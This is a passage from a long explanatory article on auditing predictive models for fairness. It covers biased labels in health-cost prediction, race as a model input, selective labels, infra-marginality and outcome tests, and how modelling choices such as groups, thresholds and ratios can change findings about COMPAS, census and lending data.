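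The tool did not use race as an input. It predicted medical costs in the following year, and those predictions were close to calibrated. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

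Both findings can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, including difficulty getting transport or time off work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

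To estimate the effect on selection, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models that differed only in their label:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% |
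|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

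The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

An insurer could still reasonably use the original score to forecast spending, and its calibration to cost would then be the relevant evidence of its fairness. But the hospital was using it to find people who needed care. Even the health label is imperfect for that purpose, because it counts only diagnosed conditions. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap is larger than the measured one. A count of conditions also doesn't show who would benefit most from the programme.

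A hospital that has only cost as a label can still reduce the harm by choosing its inputs carefully. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used all 150 inputs, and the other left out past spending and demographic details and used 128. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, whatever the size of the programme, and it enrolled more Black patients.

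If better labels are available, a small sample may be enough to choose among them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a tool called AEquity on the same health-cost problem. AEquity could identify the least biased of the three labels in the table using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) uses a simpler method, in which hospitals ask whether the prediction target is a suitable proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

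A diagnosis can mislead in much the same way as cost. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used a US health survey that asked people whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes and also gave them a blood test. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group. It did so most for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, probably because they have less access to doctors. To address this, the researchers counted a person as diabetic if either the blood test or a doctor had found the disease.

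### When an input is unreliable

The diabetes model used each person's race and ethnicity as inputs, but that did not correct its label. In the opening example, adding group membership as an input would make matters worse. If the groups are the same size, a model with no information about anyone will predict a risk of 19.5% for everybody, which is too low but equal. A model given only each person's group will predict 24% for group A and 15% for group B.

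When the label is sound but an input is less reliable for one group, including race in a model can help correct for the unreliable input. Race can also improve accuracy even when all the data are sound. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two racial groups have a close relative with cancer, and medical records capture 90% of these histories in the first group and 50% in the second. Among people with no recorded history, about 1% of the first group and 5% of the second actually have one. A missing entry is therefore weaker evidence of no family history in the second group, and a model can account for this only if it can tell the groups apart.

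Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults, recruited mainly from community health centres in the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% compared with 4.4%), even though they developed the disease slightly more often. A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of developing the cancer within ten years for white participants, but with almost no difference in odds for Black participants.

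The researchers compared a model that ignored race with one that included it and let the weight on family history differ by race. The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. The model with race was better calibrated for both groups. Including race also raised the percentage of the higher-risk half who were Black from 66.1% to 74.4%, which could mean more screening for Black patients. But the chance that the model ranked a Black participant who developed cancer above one who did not barely rose, from 60.8% to 61.1%.

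Unequal records explain only part of this shift. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants still had 38% higher odds of cancer, which Zink and colleagues attribute partly to differences in screening, access to care and environment. The result also depends on a reasonably reliable label, which here came from cancer registries, death records and follow-up surveys. The researchers warn that adding race may not help a model trained on a biased label.

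### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some people have no recorded outcome. A bank sees repayment only for the loans it approves, an employer sees performance only among those it hires, and a court sees pretrial reoffending only among those it releases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, an evaluation on the available data measures a tool's error only for the people whose outcomes the institution could see. Hospitals face a similar problem when a diagnosis requires a test they give only to some patients.

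The direction of the resulting error depends on the setting. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 300 have the outcome, and the same tool as before flags 60% of those with the outcome and 20% of those without it. This example assumes that every observed outcome is correct and that past decisions mostly agreed with the tool. A flag counts against a person in a court or a bank, so suppose the institution observes outcomes for 30% of flagged people and 90% of unflagged people. A flag counts in a person's favour at a hospital or an employer, so suppose outcomes are observed there for 90% of flagged people and 30% of unflagged people.

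| | True rate | Measured by a court or bank | Measured by a hospital or employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 8% | 43% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 67% | 18% |
| Precision | 56% | 56% | 56% |

In all four settings, the audit understates the mistake that hurts the person. The court can't identify most of the harmless people it detained, and the hospital can't identify most of the sick people it didn't test. Precision is still correct because it concerns only flagged people, whose outcomes are missing at random in this example. But with unequal police records, precision was the most distorted rate and the false negative rate was correct. An auditor has to know what is wrong with a label before deciding which rate to trust.

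Selective labels can also create a false gap between groups. Suppose the court released 30% of flagged people in group A and 60% in group B, and the tool treated both groups identically. The measured false positive rate would be 8% in group A and 14% in group B, although the true rate is 20% in both. Because the court detained more of the flagged people in group A, the tool would look more lenient towards that group.

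Weighting can sometimes correct the error. In the court's column, the data include 42 flagged and 504 unflagged people who did not reoffend. An analyst who knows that the court released 30% of flagged people and 90% of unflagged people can divide 42 by 0.3 to get 140, and 504 by 0.9 to get 560. The false positive rate is then 140 out of 700, or 20%, which is correct.

Weighting works only if the analyst can see everything related to reoffending that influenced release, which statisticians call the missing-at-random assumption. A judge who based the decision on a courtroom threat that the data doesn't record would violate it. Weighting also fails for any type of defendant the court never released. Mitchell and colleagues describe two alternatives. An analyst can extrapolate from released defendants, but models often predict poorly for unfamiliar kinds of people. Or the analyst can trust the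 judges and assume that everyone of that type would have reoffended, which Mitchell and colleagues consider unlikely.

An auditor can still calculate a range for the false positive rate without assuming what the 292 people detained by the court in the example would have done if released. That range is 7% to 35%, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion about fairness. But regulators often ask instead whether another tool would be more accurate and no less fair. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) proves that this question can have a firm answer even when many outcomes are missing.

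Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by the share of correct classifications and fairness by demographic parity. Their method tests whether the current tool would be among the best available under at least one possible pattern of missing outcomes. If not, the method constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. If they assume that outcomes are missing at random, they can estimate the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and can use other measures too. They have not yet published an application to real data.

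*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers using a second model to fill in the missing labels, so that an auditor can compare everyone, not just the people an institution accepted. But the second model usually has to learn from accepted people, so it may be wrong about the rest. Demographic parity avoids this problem. In lending, for example, *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that repayment can take years to observe, but a gap in approval rates is visible at once. Approval rates are therefore useful for monitoring, but they don't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

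*COMBO and COMMA* (2025) presents software that estimates how often records misstate an outcome, and applies it to whether defendants reoffended or missed their trial date. Correcting inaccurate records doesn't recover missing ones, so the researchers could still check their predictions only on defendants whom the court had released.

The most direct remedy is to collect some of the missing outcomes, which is much easier in some settings than in others. A hospital can test a random sample of patients regardless of their predicted risk, as the diabetes survey did, usually with little harm. A lender can approve a random sample of applicants just below its cutoff, but some of them will default and may be worse off for having borrowed. A court can hardly release people at random if it believes they are dangerous. If cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, the court can instead study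 defendants whom lenient judges released but stricter judges would have detained. Outcomes would still be missing for the people whom even lenient judges detain.

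## When does a gap between groups show a fault in the model?

Even if every recorded outcome is correct and none is missing, a model can have different error rates for different groups. Suppose a court estimates each defendant's risk of rearrest as well as its information allows, and detains everyone whose estimated risk is above 50%. Two groups of 1,000 defendants each have different mixes of risk.

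| Risk of rearrest | Group A | Group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 400 | Release |
| 30% | 300 | 300 | Release |
| 60% | 300 | 200 | Detain |
| 90% | 300 | 100 | Detain |

The court detains 150 of the 450 people in group A who would not be rearrested, a false positive rate of 33%. In group B, it detains 90 of 660, or 14%. The false negative rates are 18% for group A and 38% for group B, and precision is 75% and 70%. All three rates differ, even though the court always treats people with the same risk the same way.

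Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a court holds two groups to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. An error rate also counts people far from the threshold. The 300 people in group A with a 90% risk would be detained under almost any threshold, but they raise that group's precision.

Error rates can differ even when base rates are equal. Suppose half of one group has a 10% risk of rearrest and the other half a 90% risk, while a second group is split between 40% and 60%, so that half of each group will be rearrested. If the court uses a 50% threshold, the false positive and false negative rates are both 10% in the first group and 40% in the second. The court is using its information correctly, but it knows less about who in the second group will be rearrested, which is a good reason to look for better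 information about that group.

### The case against equalising error rates

In the table, the court could raise group B's false positive rate to 33% by detaining about 186 more people from that group with a risk of only 30%. About 130 of them would not have been rearrested. Or it could lower group A's rate to 14% by releasing about 222 people with a 60% risk, while still detaining people from group B with the same risk.

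*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) uses harms like these to argue against requiring equal error rates. It proves that, for almost every combination of risk distributions, the decision rule with the greatest total benefit violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it doesn't show that the gaps must be large. It also assumes that each kind of mistake does the same harm to anyone it affects, that places are unlimited, and that a decision about one person doesn't affect others. These assumptions suit medical screening better than detention, which courts use partly to protect other people.

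An institution can also equalise error rates by making its predictions worse. A 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* used a model to estimate the risk of violent rearrest in the Broward County data. The model ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. When it compared a person who was rearrested with one who wasn't, it gave the rearrested person the higher score 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants. Black defendants still had a much higher false positive rate. The researchers then averaged the scores of high-risk and low-risk Black defendants together. The false positive rates became equal only when the 76% figure for Black defendants had fallen to 57%, where 50% is no better than chance.

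A change that hurts a group can also lower its false positive rate. If police began arresting 400 more people from group A, each with a 10% risk, the court would release them all. The group's false positive rate would drop from 33% to 19%, even though the court would still detain the same people as before.

Error rates are more informative when the task should be equally hard for every group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. There is little reason to expect one group's speech to be inherently harder to transcribe, so the gap points to a fault, probably too little training data from Black speakers.

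### Outcome tests

Researchers also compare success rates to look for discrimination in human decisions. The economist Gary Becker proposed this method, now called the outcome test. If approved borrowers from one group default less often than those from another, the lender may be setting a higher bar for the first group. With police searches, a lower success rate is the warning sign. If searches of one group find drugs or weapons less often, officers may be searching its members on weaker evidence.

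The outcome test needs outcomes only for people who got the loan or were searched, so it avoids the problem of missing outcomes that other audits face. But it is vulnerable to infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers. The outcome test would suggest that officers set a lower bar for searching Black drivers, although the bar is the same for both groups.

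Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose checking decision rates as well. In lending, their test finds discrimination against a group only if its members receive loans less often and also repay them more often. The test assumes that as the chance of repayment rises, one group's share of the applicants at that level either keeps rising or keeps falling. Under this assumption, the proof shows that both differences could not occur together if the lender held the group to the same standard as others, or a lower one.

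- If the group is more creditworthy overall, it would receive loans at least as often as the other group.
- If it is less creditworthy overall, its approved borrowers would repay no more often than the other group's.

Neither case can produce both fewer loans and better repayment, so the group must have faced a higher bar.

The assumption fails when risk is much easier to judge in one group. Suppose half the people in one group have a 10% chance of carrying contraband and half have a 90% chance, while the second group is split evenly between 40% and 60%. If police search everyone above 35%, they search half of the first group and find contraband in 90% of those searches. They search all of the second group and find it in 50%. The combined test would wrongly indicate discrimination against the second group. This could happen in practice. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that innocent people who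 expect discrimination may act nervously, which makes them harder to distinguish from guilty people.

Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions. When they applied the test to 2.8 million stops made by 56 California police agencies in 2022, it indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people in searches and 32 against Hispanic people. The outcome test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. The combined test provides much better evidence than success rates alone, but it can't establish intent. In the version published in 2025, they note that a lender could apply a double standard by accident if it underestimated one group's chance of repayment.

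### Four ways that groups can differ

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) works out which gaps to expect from the best possible predictor. It uses causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In some graphs the inputs influence the outcome, as debt influences default, and in others the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. The graphs link group membership to unrecorded factors that differ between groups, rather than treating membership itself as a cause.

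| Difference between groups | Possible example | Guaranteed if the model can't use group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: the inputs differ, but the same inputs imply the same risk | One group of loan applicants has more debt, which affects default equally in both groups | Calibration |
| Outcome shift: the inputs are alike, but the same inputs imply different risks | Two groups of defendants have similar records, but one lives farther from court and misses more hearings | Neither |
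| Label shift: the outcome is more common in one group, but produces the same inputs | An infection is more common in one group of patients but causes the same symptoms in both | Equalized odds |
| Presentation shift: the outcome is equally common, but produces different inputs | Two groups of job applicants are equally skilled, but skilled people in one are less likely to hold a certificate | Neither |

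The best predictor that can use group membership is calibrated in all four cases, but it isn't guaranteed to satisfy equalized odds in any of them. An auditor who finds unequal error rates therefore can't conclude that the model is badly built.

Under label shift, adding group membership to a model can create a gap in error rates. Suppose an infection affects 40% of one group and 10% of another, and a test is positive for 80% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people in both. A positive result means an 84% chance of infection in the first group but only 47% in the second. With equal-sized groups, a model that ignores group membership assigns 73% to everyone who tests positive. At a threshold of 50%, it flags all of them, so the error rates match, but the score is too low for the first group and too high for the second. A model that uses group membership gives the correct chances, but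 at the same threshold it flags nobody in the second group. It misses every infected person there, compared with 20% in the first group. A hospital would probably do better to lower the threshold than to discard the more accurate score.

### When the data leave people out

These guarantees assume that the data represent the people an institution will use the model on. Pfohl and colleagues also consider selection bias, where some kinds of people are more likely than others to enter the data. How selection bias affects the best predictor with access to group membership depends on what drives selection.

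If selection into the data depends only on the model's inputs or on group membership, the model remains calibrated for everyone. If it depends only on the outcome, the scores are wrong by the same amount in each group. In one simulation, the data included 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of people without it. A person with a true risk of 50% would appear to have a risk of 67%, whichever group they belonged to.

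If selection into the data depends on both outcome and group, the same score can correspond to different true risks in different groups. Another simulation included 80% of people without the outcome, but 50% of those with it in one group and 25% in the other. A true risk of 50% would appear as 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. The model would look calibrated in the selected data, so an auditor would need outside knowledge of how people were selected to find the fault.

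### Comparing similar people

An auditor who suspects that a gap comes from different mixes of people can compare a group with a reweighted version of the whole population. To check whether debt explains a gap in loan predictions, for example, the auditor gives more weight to people whose level of debt is common in the group. If the model performs equally well on the group and the reweighted population, the difference in debt can account for the gap. Pfohl and colleagues apply this method to the inputs, the outcome and the score.

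In the court example, reweighting everyone to match group A's mix of risk scores gives a false positive rate of 33%, the same as group A's, so the difference in the groups' mix of scores explains the whole gap.

A bad model can pass these checks too. Under covariate shift, even a very inaccurate model that ignores group membership performs equally well in each group for people with the same inputs. Reweighting by score in effect tests whether people with the same score have the same risk in each group, which can also miss discrimination. The earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a bank that scores applicants only by postcode. If Black and white applicants within each postcode default equally often, the score is calibrated. But the bank can still refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in postcodes with many defaults, by ignoring information that would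 distinguish them from their neighbours.

Pfohl and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data, training each model on 50,000 cases and evaluating it on another 20,000. The results generally matched the theory. Adding group membership as an input usually improved the models' predictions, except under covariate shift or when the other inputs already revealed the group.

They also used California census records for two tasks:

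| | Income above $50,000 | Enrolment in public health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | About 950,000 | About 729,000 |
| White people with the outcome | 50% | 30% |
| Black people with the outcome | 33% | 51% |
| Effect of adding race and ethnicity | Small improvements | Better predictions for nearly every group |
| Do the inputs explain the gaps in performance? | To a greater degree | Generally not |

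So the same kind of gap had different explanations in two tasks drawn from the same census. The income model also probably had a fault, because its scores were miscalibrated for a combined category of only 8,910 records that included Native American and Pacific Islander people. Adding race and ethnicity as an input didn't fix the miscalibration, but training a separate model for each group did. The researchers suggest that the category may have been too small for the shared model to fit well.

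### Two assumptions about the data

A careful statistical explanation of a gap still depends on what the data represent. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities that should matter for a decision, such as ability, from the records used as proxies for them, such as exam results. They describe two assumptions about how the records relate to the qualities.

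One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records measure the relevant qualities reasonably accurately. An institution can then be fair by treating people with similar records similarly, and a gap in its decisions may reflect a real difference between groups. Another assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so a gap in the records must come from distortion by society or the measurement process. It then makes sense to correct the decisions towards demographic parity. This second assumption can also be a moral position, that an institution should treat groups as alike for a particular decision even if they currently differ.

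Exam results alone can't show which assumption is right. Lower scores in one group could mean that the group has less ability or that the test understates its ability. An employer would pass over better candidates by hiring equal shares of each group if the scores are accurate, or by hiring strictly by score if they aren't. Outside evidence can help, as the blood tests did for diabetes in the previous section. Both assumptions can also be false, because groups can differ while the records exaggerate the difference.

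### Using race to correct a score

In the diabetes example in Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, the gap between groups clearly shows a fault in the model. Earlier research suggests that people benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. A model that used age and body mass index (BMI), but not race or ethnicity, understated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overstated it for white patients. It gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, when the real rate among Asian patients with that estimated risk was close to 2%. It gave a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, when the real figure was 1.3%. Compared with a model that included race and ethnicity, it would have wrongly left out nearly 14% of Asian patients and needlessly screened about 9% of white patients.

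Including race and ethnicity fixed the calibration but left the error rates unequal. At the 1.5% risk threshold, screening missed 1.7% of white patients with diabetes but less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Setting the threshold at 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would equalise these rates at 0.7%. But it would mean testing white patients who were unlikely to benefit and excluding Asian patients who probably would. In this setting, the calibration gap is a better reason to change the model than the gap in error rates.

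Courts have a similar problem with gender. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 were rearrested, compared with about 65% of men. A judge who treated women and men with the same score alike would hold women to a stricter standard.

Some doctors and researchers object to using race in clinical formulas because they worry that it stigmatises patients, weakens trust in medicine and encourages the false belief that racial groups are biologically distinct. Hospitals have largely replaced a kidney-function formula that included race, partly out of concern that it gave Black patients lower priority for transplants.

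The medical benefit of including race in a risk model can be smaller than the improvement in calibration suggests. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, found that 84% of Asian patients and at least 93% of patients in each other group would get the same screening decision with or without race in the model. Most of the people whose decision changed were close to the threshold, where the benefits and costs of screening nearly cancel out. If a screening costs $100 in money and inconvenience, using race was worth about $1.50 per person on average, and about $8 per Asian patient.

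Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, found the same pattern for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Using race changed the decision for no more than 5% of people, and the gain in any group was at most equivalent to correctly treating 17 extra people per 10,000. But the gain was larger when treatment was scarce. If only the quarter of people at highest risk of heart disease could have statins, the gain from using race would be equivalent to about 80 extra correct treatments per 10,000 Black patients. Leaving race out therefore loses little medical benefit in a clinic with unlimited tests, but may lose much more in a programme with few places.

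Lenders have less choice, because US law bars them from using race in credit decisions. A bank that finds its score miscalibrated for one racial group has to look for other inputs, and these may not correct the problem. In the diabetes data, the miscalibration persisted even after Coots and colleagues added family history, income, insurance and several other inputs.

### Gaps that an accurate model leaves in place

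A gap can be unjust even if the model is accurate. In the first table, a person from group A who would not be rearrested has a 33% chance of detention, compared with 14% for such a person from group B. More people in group A may be at high risk because of poverty or past discrimination, which the person from group A did nothing to cause. The earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* accepts that past discrimination contributes to differences in reoffending, but argues that it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately identifying those differences. That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but it doesn't justify the court's decision to detain everyone whose risk is above 50%.

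The court could raise its threshold to 70% for everyone. The false positive rates would fall to 7% in group A and 2% in group B, and the court would still treat people with equal risk equally. But it would release another 500 people, 300 of whom would be rearrested. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm detention and crime do, which the court can't settle by using a better risk model.

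It is often better to change the conditions that create the risk, for example by paying for defendants' transport to court. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated this for a city where Black residents live farther from the court on average, so their rides cost more. The plan that increased court appearances the most added 730 and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving Black residents half of the rides added 710 appearances. The researchers also surveyed 144 people in the United States about this choice, and only 19% preferred the plan with the most appearances.

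## Which modelling choices can change or reverse a fairness finding?

Two analysts can study the same system with the same label and accurate records, and still disagree about how large a gap is or even which group is worse off. This can happen because each makes modelling choices before calculating the gap, and the setting often makes one option seem natural.

| Choice | How the setting influences it |
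|---|---|
| The question | Courts usually compare release with detention. Lenders could also compare the size and length of loans. |
| Population and period | A bank has records of people who applied, and a court has records of people whom police arrested. |
| Groups | Discrimination law names the relevant groups for employers, lenders and landlords. Other institutions have more freedom. |
| Inputs | US law bars lenders from using race, but hospitals can use it. |
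| Threshold | A programme with few places takes the people at the top of its list. A court can act on everyone above a fixed risk. |
| Metric | Audits of punitive uses tend to compare false positives, and audits of assistive uses tend to compare false negatives. |
| Difference or ratio | A US legal test divides one group's selection rate by another's, which makes ratios common in hiring. |
| Small groups | A national lender may have thousands of records for a small group. A single hospital or employer may have a dozen. |

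### The question, the population and the period

An analyst has to decide which decision is good for the person. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, describe experiments on COMPAS data in which researchers treated a high-risk prediction as the preferred outcome, simply because "high risk" was the positive label. (One of the authors had noticed this several times while reviewing conference papers.)

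The mistake can reverse a finding. In the running table, group A is worse off if a flag leads to detention, but group B is worse off if it leads to a benefit.

A gap also depends on who is in the data. Mitchell and colleagues point out that lenders target some people with offers, so unfairness can arise before anyone applies. Suppose each of two groups contains 1,000 people who would repay a loan, and 800 of them apply in one group but only 400 in the other. If a bank approves 90% of these applicants in both groups, there is no gap among them, but the bank lends to 72% of all the people who would repay in the first group and 36% in the second. The bank has good reason to study its applicants, but a regulator interested in access to credit would need data on the wider population.

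The effect of a fairness correction can also vary by location. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built new datasets from US census surveys and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They applied corrections for demographic parity in each state. One correction, which alters the training data, reduced the demographic parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Another, which sets a separate threshold for each group, lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others.

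Even for a national result, an analyst has to choose whether to apply the correction to the whole country at once or state by state. When Ding and colleagues altered the training data for the whole country at once, a gap of 16.6 percentage points remained between white and Black people. Altering it state by state left a gap of 14.0 points and gave slightly better accuracy. Models behaved unpredictably when the researchers moved them from one state to another, but gaps barely changed between 2014 and 2018.

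The follow-up period should match the period the decision covers. A pretrial release decision covers the time before a case ends, but Bao and colleagues note that ProPublica's two-year period included arrests after cases had closed. A parole board might reasonably want the two-year period.

ProPublica also misapplied its two-year period. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the journalists left out people with less than two years of records if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. Suppose 1,000 people have two full years of records and 400 of them have a new arrest, while another 500 people have shorter records and 150 of them have a new arrest. The correct rate is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Adding only the 150 people with shorter records and a new arrest gives 550 out of 1,150, or 48%.

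This error made the base rates and precision in the COMPAS dispute too high. It did not affect the false positive rates, because those are calculated only from people with no new arrest, and ProPublica had selected that group correctly. The error therefore does not undermine ProPublica's main finding, but it does make the precision figures that Northpointe cited in reply less reliable.

### COMPAS as a general test dataset

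Researchers often test new corrections on COMPAS data even when they aren't interested in courts. Bao and colleagues argue that this leaves out the facts needed to interpret a result. Judges can ignore a score, and local officials decide which scores lead to which recommendations, so a correction that narrows a gap in the dataset may have no effect on who goes to jail. Bao and colleagues also cite a study in which the predicted chance of rearrest that counted as "high risk" ranged from 10% to 42%, depending on the tool.

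The paper also explains why the practice continues. Reviewers expect researchers to compare a new method with older ones on the same data, and conference deadlines leave little time to learn about a different dataset. The paper recommends well-designed simulations instead.

*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticism but still includes COMPAS results so that readers can compare its method with an earlier one. That seems reasonable as long as nobody draws conclusions about courts from the comparison. Documentation on the website of the R Project, which maintains a programming language for statistics, describes a ready-made version of the data but advises against using it to benchmark new fairness methods.

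### Defining the groups

Merging groups can hide a gap completely. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants, 70% of 600 Asian applicants and 45% of 400 Black applicants. An analyst who combines the Asian and Black applicants finds that the lender approved 600 out of 1,000, or 60%, and reports no gap. If the analyst keeps the groups separate, the approval rate for Black applicants is 15 points lower than for white applicants. Averaging the two groups' ratios to the white approval rate also hides most of this gap, because the ratios are 1.17 and 0.75, which average 0.96.

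Analysts sometimes merge groups because their software requires it. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) compared correction methods on five datasets. Some of the methods could handle only two groups, such as "white" and "not white".

The choice of cutoff between groups can also exaggerate a gap. One of the five datasets, on credit in Germany, divides applicants at age 25 because earlier researchers had found that this age gave the most discriminatory result. That cutoff is useful for testing whether a correction can close a large gap, but it is a poor way to estimate how differently lenders treat younger and older people.

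Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, recommend also checking combinations of characteristics. They cite a study of three commercial systems that classified people's gender from photographs. The systems' error rates were higher for women with darker skin than for women overall or people with darker skin overall.

Barocas and colleagues also warn that something other than group membership may explain a gap. A US government evaluation of face recognition found that systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person when the person was Asian. But the time between the photographs also differed between groups, which may have caused the gap. An analyst could compare only pairs taken a similar time apart, or test a range of intervals within each group. The second approach requires more data but can reveal a gap that appears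 only at long intervals.

### Moving the threshold

Adult, a dataset from a 1994 US census survey, has appeared in more than 300 papers on fairness. The usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ding and colleagues traced the original survey and rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes so they could try cutoffs from $6,000 to $70,000.

"Retiring Adult" found that $50,000 was an unusually high income cutoff. The median income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A standard model was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women, so it appeared to work best for disadvantaged groups. But a rule that predicted an income below $50,000 for everyone would be right for about 88% of Black people and 89% of women.

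Moving the cutoff substantially changed the gaps in both selection rates and true positive rates. Enforcing demographic parity also reduced accuracy much more at cutoffs near $25,000 than near the standard $50,000, so researchers who tested only the standard cutoff would have underestimated the loss.

The meaning of a fixed cutoff can also change over time. About 24% of people earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and 37% of the workers in Ding and colleagues' 2018 data did. The gap between white and Black people's true positive rates was 11.5 percentage points in the older data and 14.8 in the newer data. Ding and colleagues conclude that larger datasets and social progress do not necessarily reduce gaps. They may be right, but the two datasets differ in the difficulty of the task as well as the year.

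No institution makes decisions at the income cutoff in the Adult dataset, so no value is the correct one. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), a study of how anonymising data affects fairness, sensibly sets the cutoff at the median income and then varies it. An audit of a real programme should start from the cutoff the programme uses.

### Differences and ratios

Suppose a lender approves 95% of applicants in group A and 99% in group B. The ratio of approval rates is 0.96, which suggests near-equality. But the lender refuses 5% of group A and 1% of group B, so applicants in group A are five times as likely to be refused. The difference in rates is 4 percentage points whether we compare approvals or refusals.

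The choice of measure can also determine whether a change looks like progress. Suppose the same lender had previously refused many more people.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Group A refused | 40% | 5% |
| Group B refused | 20% | 1% |
| Difference | 20 points | 4 points |
| Ratio of approval rates (A to B) | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Ratio of refusal rates (A to B) | 2 | 5 |

The new system is fairer when judged by the difference or the approval ratio, but less fair when judged by the refusal ratio. The difference measures how many extra people are affected, which is 40 in every 1,000 under the new system. The refusal ratio measures how unevenly the remaining harm is distributed. Readers can calculate either measure if the analyst reports all four refusal rates.

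Barocas and colleagues suggest reporting the error rate instead of the success rate, because readers tend to see numbers close to 100% as similar. If a workplace's face recognition system fails to recognise 2% of employees instead of 1%, twice as many people can't get to work, but the success rate only falls from 99% to 98%.

Friedler and colleagues found that many fairness measures rose and fell together in their experiments. They recommend reporting each group's error rates along with either the ratio of selection rates or the difference between them. Reporting only the ratio or only the difference works well when rates are moderate, but it can mislead when a decision is very common or very rare, as the lender example shows.

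### Small groups

Even a perfectly fair model will show gaps in a small sample. Suppose a hospital's tool misses 20% of sick patients in every group. If an auditor has records for *n* sick patients in a group, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / *n*).

With 2,500 sick patients, the standard error is 0.8 points, and the measured rate will usually be between 18% and 22%. With 25 sick patients, the standard error is 8 points, and the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 36%. The precision depends on how many people in the group have the outcome, so a group of 250 patients has only 25 useful records for this purpose if 10% of them are sick.

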